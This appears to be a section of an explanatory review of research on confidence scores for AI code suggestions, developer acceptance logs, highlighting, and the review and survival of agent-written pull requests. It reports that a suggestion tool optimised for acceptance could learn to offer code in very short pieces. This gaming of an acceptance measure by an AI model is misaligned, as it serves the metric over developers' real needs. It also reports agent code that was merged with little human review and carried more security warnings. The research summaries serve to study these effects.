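| Mercury | 30% | 17.0% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

On MBPP and Mercury, GPT-4o's error rate was already below the 30% target, so the method withheld almost nothing. GPT-4o also met the target on HumanEval, but the method withheld 84% of the programs. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the calibration set was probably too small to show that the error rate was below 30% without a large safety margin.

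Adding test results to the confidence score let the tool show more programs. With GPT-3.5 on HumanEval and a target of 25%, the tool withheld 22% of the programs and reduced the share of wrong programs from 30.5% to 11.2%.

Both guarantees apply to finished programs, and neither would automatically hold for a tool that accepts code line by line. Such a tool makes many decisions per program, so errors would accumulate even if the error rate per line were small.

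## What developers accept, keep and edit

Developers already accept code piece by piece whenever they take a suggested line and keep typing. Coding tools log millions of these decisions, which are a readily available source of labels for confidence scores. But a developer may accept a suggestion and soon delete it, or keep it for months before anyone notices a bug.

### What it means to accept code

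Tools offer code in units of very different sizes, and developers accept each in a different way.

| Unit | How the developer accepts it | What the record can miss |
|---|---|---|
| First words of a suggestion | Selects part of the greyed-out text | Developers who accept everything and delete the rest |
| Line or block | Presses a key, usually Tab | Whether the developer read it first |
| Edit to existing code | Applies a proposed patch | Whether the patch solved the problem |
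| An agent's whole change | Commits it or merges it into the project | Drafts the agent rewrote along the way |

Whether a line is recorded as kept also depends on when someone checks. If a developer accepts `return age > 18` and corrects it six weeks later, the line counts as kept after one month and as edited after two, although it was wrong from the start. Developers also dismiss correct lines, as in the earlier `is_adult` example.

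Some errors never reach the project's history. *Between the Commits* (2026) uses transcripts of coding sessions to examine a codebase written entirely by AI. In 15 of 105 cases where the AI wrote code, it made a mistake that was gone before the next commit. Eight mistakes were in tests, four were in the program itself, and in three cases the AI had changed the program without updating its tests.

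### Confidence and acceptance in 24.8 million records

Koohestani and colleagues tested whether token probabilities predict which code suggestions developers accept in JetBrains editors. Their logs cover 24,767,961 suggestions shown on 759,983 devices from January to July 2025, all generated by Mellum, a JetBrains model with 4 billion parameters. The raw confidence score was the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Developers accepted 28% of the suggestions in Java, 24% in Python and 23% in Kotlin, or 26% overall.

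The researchers first fitted one Platt curve for all developers, using about 20,000 code samples instead of the logs. They hid passages in the samples, had the model fill them in, and labelled each result by its similarity to the original. They then tested the curve on what developers had done with real suggestions.

They also fitted curves for individual developers. As each new batch of decisions came in, they tested the curve's predictions against it before using it to update the curve.

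| Confidence score | ECE | Brier score | Brier skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.301 | 0.300 | −0.558 |
| One curve for everyone | 0.092 | 0.195 | −0.015 |
| One curve per person | 0.066 | 0.166 | 0.020 |
| One curve per person and project | 0.068 | 0.165 | 0.013 |

The shared curve removed most of the overconfidence but still did slightly worse than predicting a 26% chance of acceptance every time. Separate curves for each programming language were no better overall.

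The curve was fitted using similarity to existing code but tested on acceptance, which may be part of the problem. An ECE of 0.092 means that the squared gaps between confidence and acceptance average at least 0.0085. Removing these gaps would raise the skill score to roughly 0.03. But the per-person curves were fitted to real decisions, and their skill scores averaged only 0.020.

Personal curves improve the Brier score mostly by capturing how often each developer accepts suggestions. A skill of 0.020 implies that always predicting a developer's own acceptance rate would have scored about 0.169, close to the curves' 0.166. Skill varied widely between developers (standard deviation 0.107), so many personal curves probably did worse than that simple prediction.

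Average skill improved with more data, from 0.009 for the least active developers to 0.024 for the most active. When each project had its own curve, average skill fell to −0.040 where there was little activity.

Developers accepted only part of a suggestion in 0.059% of the records, or about 14,600 times. This low rate isn't evidence that the first half of a suggestion is less reliable than the whole, because it is often easier to accept everything and delete the unwanted part than to select the wanted part.

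### How developers want to see confidence

In the same study, three designers and five developers helped develop two ways of showing confidence in the editor. One marked an autocompletion in yellow and showed a tooltip when the developer hovered over it. The other highlighted doubtful lines in a larger block of generated code.

The researchers then showed pictures of both designs to 153 professional developers. Both designs had median ratings of 3 out of 5 for usefulness and 2 out of 5 for disruption. Asked to choose, 76 developers preferred the highlighted lines, 55 preferred the autocompletion marker and 17 wanted neither.

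Koohestani and colleagues conclude that developers prefer colours to numbers. The evidence for this comes from the design sessions and interviews, because neither design in the survey showed a number. The survey also didn't test whether either design leads to better decisions.

### Highlighting tokens that may need editing

In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested how highlights affect programmers' work. They gave 30 programmers at a large technology company three short Python tasks, each with a faulty solution that Codex wrote in 2022. The programmers had ten minutes per task to correct the code and could run tests at any time.

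Each programmer saw one solution without highlights, one with the least probable tokens highlighted, and one with the tokens that programmers were most likely to edit highlighted. To identify the likely edits, the researchers had asked nine other programmers to correct the same solutions, with six working on each. The researchers highlighted a token if at least four of the six had changed it. Both kinds of highlighting covered about the same amount of text.

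| Average result | No highlights | Low token probability | Likely to need editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, in minutes | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 74% | 35% |
| Usefulness of highlights, from 1 to 7 | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Highlighting the tokens likely to need editing saved developers about a minute compared with highlighting improbable tokens. The evidence that it saved time over no highlights was weaker (p = 0.066), and the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The time limit probably hid part of the saving, because 70% of attempts ran out of time with no highlights or with improbable tokens highlighted, compared with 44% when likely edits were highlighted.

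Improbable tokens were often harmless. Many were at the start of a function, a condition or a return statement, where the model had several ways to continue, and others were new variable names. In one solution, Codex used `end` as a keyword, though Python has no such keyword, and the token was too probable to be highlighted. In another, the only fault the tests could detect was an extra `"0"`. The highlights missed it and marked correct words such as `class` and `return`.

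Programmers largely ignored highlights on improbable tokens. They left 77% of these tokens unchanged without highlighting and 74% with it. Highlighting the tokens likely to need editing lowered the share left unchanged from 54% to 35%.

This was close to a best case for predicting edits, because the predictions came from people who had corrected the same code. A commercial tool would have to learn from edits to other programs, and it would learn nothing about mistakes that developers overlook and so don't edit.

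Neither kind of highlight can mark missing code. In the task with the extra `"0"`, deleting it was enough to pass the tests but left an edge case unhandled. Three of the nine programmers who saw the edit-based highlights submitted this incomplete fix. The share was similar in the other conditions, but these three submitted it sooner. Several participants said they assumed unhighlighted code was correct.

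### When to withhold a suggestion

A tool can also use acceptance data to decide whether to show a suggestion at all. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, start from the developer's time. Reading a suggestion takes time whether or not the developer accepts it. Accepting it replaces writing the code with editing the suggestion, which is usually quicker. Showing it saves time on average only if

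$$P(\text{accept}) > \frac{\text{time to check} + \text{time spent waiting}}{\text{time to write after rejecting} - \text{time to edit after accepting}}$$

Suppose a developer needs 4 seconds to check a suggestion, 20 seconds to write the code without it and 5 seconds to edit it after accepting it. With no waiting time, the threshold is $4/(20 - 5)$, or about 27%. The formula assumes that developers accept only code worth editing. A hidden bug that takes an hour to find would greatly change the result.

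The researchers couldn't predict these times well, so they predicted acceptance instead. They used logs of about 169,000 suggestions that GitHub Copilot made to 535 Microsoft employees writing Python over two weeks. Their classifier used Copilot's confidence, the surrounding code, the suggestion itself and the developer's recent actions. For developers it had not seen before, it distinguished accepted from rejected suggestions with an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.63 without information about the suggestion.

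At a cautious setting, the classifier would have hidden 25% of the suggestions, and developers had rejected 95% of those. At a more aggressive setting, it would have hidden 53%, and developers had rejected 91% of those.

The aggressive setting loses more useful code than one would expect from the 91% figure. Developers accepted 22.5 of every 100 suggestions in the test data. Hiding 53 of every 100 would remove about 4.6 of the accepted ones, or a fifth, and raise the acceptance rate among the rest to about 38%. Mozannar and colleagues estimate 45.6%, but their formula removes 4.6% of the accepted suggestions instead of 4.6 per 100 shown. GitHub has since built a simple version of the method into Copilot.

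Acceptance also depends on what the developer is doing. For a smaller dataset, 21 programmers watched recordings of their own sessions and labelled their activity at each moment, such as thinking or checking documentation. Adding these labels raised the accuracy of acceptance predictions from 62% to 84%. A developer busy with something else may ignore even a good suggestion, which could help explain the low predictive skill in the JetBrains logs.

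### Why acceptance favours short pieces

Acceptance rates can make small units of code look more reliable than they are. Suppose a developer has a 90% chance of accepting each line of a five-line function, independently of the others, and accepts the whole function only if every line is acceptable. The acceptance rate would be 90% for single lines and 59% for whole functions, although the code is the same.

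Mozannar and colleagues checked whether a classifier trained on acceptance would learn this bias. They cut off correct solutions to the 164 HumanEval problems after every token, producing a series of longer and longer suggestions. Each suggestion was the start of correct code, so the best choice was usually the complete solution. But when the prompt already included at least one line of the solution, the classifier gave its highest score to a suggestion in the shortest fifth for more than 60 problems. For at least 40, the highest-scoring suggestion was a single token.

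A tool trained to maximize acceptance could therefore learn to suggest code in very short pieces. The bias toward short suggestions may come partly from Copilot's own suggestions, which supplied all the training data and may often have been short.

### When an agent writes the whole change

Developers who use a coding agent often see the code only after the agent has edited several files. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to publish their logs, most of them using Claude Code. Of the code that agents produced, 59% reached a commit, and developers chose to leave out most of the rest.

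| Who wrote the committed code | Share of sessions | Agent's code that reached a commit | Security warnings added per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | 25% | – | 0.12 |
| Developer and agent | 34% | 56% | 0.15 |
| Agent, at least 99% of lines | 41% | 65% | 0.47 |

Developers kept the largest share of agent code in the sessions that added the most security warnings. Baumann and colleagues note that developers may have kept more code because it was better or because they scrutinized it less. The warnings make better code a less plausible explanation, but they come from an automatic scanner and may include false alarms. Developers may also use agents for different kinds of work in different sessions.

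In a shared project, accepting a change usually means merging a pull request, a proposed change that other developers can review first. Some merges involve very little review. In the data behind *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), 58% of merged pull requests from agents were merged within six minutes of creation. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a finding that 61% of agent pull requests have no record of human review.

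Project habits also affect whether a change is merged. In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' fixes for slow code, projects that had merged at most 40% of earlier agent pull requests accepted 33% of these fixes, while those that had merged over 90% accepted 84%.

A rejected change isn't necessarily wrong either. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) classifies 353 rejections by hand. Of these, 36% showed a clear failure by the agent, 31% had other causes, such as a duplicate or abandoned request, and the remaining 33% had too little evidence to determine the cause.

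### What happens after the merge

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for later pull requests that fixed a fault in an earlier one. A language model checked each candidate, and a person who reviewed a sample of the fixes it identified found that about 90% were genuine. Within 30 days, 3.7% of agents' merged pull requests needed a fix, compared with 2.3% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). For about 70% of the fixes to agents' work, the agent that wrote the original pull request also wrote the fix.

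These rates count only faults that someone noticed and fixed within a month, so they underestimate how many merged changes contain bugs.

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked individual lines instead. Its data include 2,802 merged pull requests from 215 projects. With each pull request weighted equally, 28% of agents' lines had changed by the end of 2025, compared with 34.5% of human-written lines.

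Code written by agents can need more fixes and still last longer, because most changes to a line are not bug fixes, and a fix can add new lines without touching the old ones. A line may also survive because nobody uses it.

The result for lines also depends on the agent and the method of analysis. Rahman and colleagues ran 88 versions of the comparison, varying choices such as how to follow a line when it moves and whether to compare code only within the same project. In nearly all of them, code from agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, lasted about as long as human code or longer. Code from Devin, which works more independently, appeared to change sooner than human code in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects, but in only three after the researchers allowed for lines in one project tending to change together. They found no difference within projects.

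Both studies use pull requests from before August 2025, so they describe older agents than those in use today.

### Does reviewing in small steps catch more errors?

Small changes are easier to accept. A study summarised in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) found that larger pull requests were merged less often for every agent it covered. *Pomona* (2026) reports that one team at the financial data company Bloomberg tried a tool that sends small improvements as separate pull requests. The team accepted 32 of 39, 28 of them without changes.

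Small changes are not always safer. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) analyses 330,000 pull requests from 182 projects and counts bugs that reviewers missed and someone fixed later. Such bugs were most common in very small and very large pull requests, and least common in those with about ten files. Reviewers of a tiny change may not see enough of the surrounding code to judge it, although small and large changes may also differ in other ways.

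An experiment can separate the effect of size from these other differences. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018), 28 developers reviewed a change either as a whole or split into coherent parts. Those who reviewed the split change reported fewer false problems but found no more real defects.

Working in steps may help more while an agent is still writing. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 developers use an agent on 33 open issues in familiar projects. The developers resolved about half of the issues, and they succeeded more often when they worked through an issue in steps than when they handed it over all at once. The researchers did not assign these approaches at random, so the developers who worked in steps may have been more skilled or had easier issues.

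More checking doesn't guarantee that a developer will catch a defect. In the user study in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants went beyond the required check in 65 of 71 cases. Some still failed to deal with a defect after seeing evidence of it.

No controlled experiment appears to have compared accepting AI-written code piece by piece with accepting the finished program. The 2018 experiment comes closest, but its reviewers received code that was already complete. Splitting up a finished change can't test whether checking each piece before the model writes the next would stop an early mistake from shaping later code.
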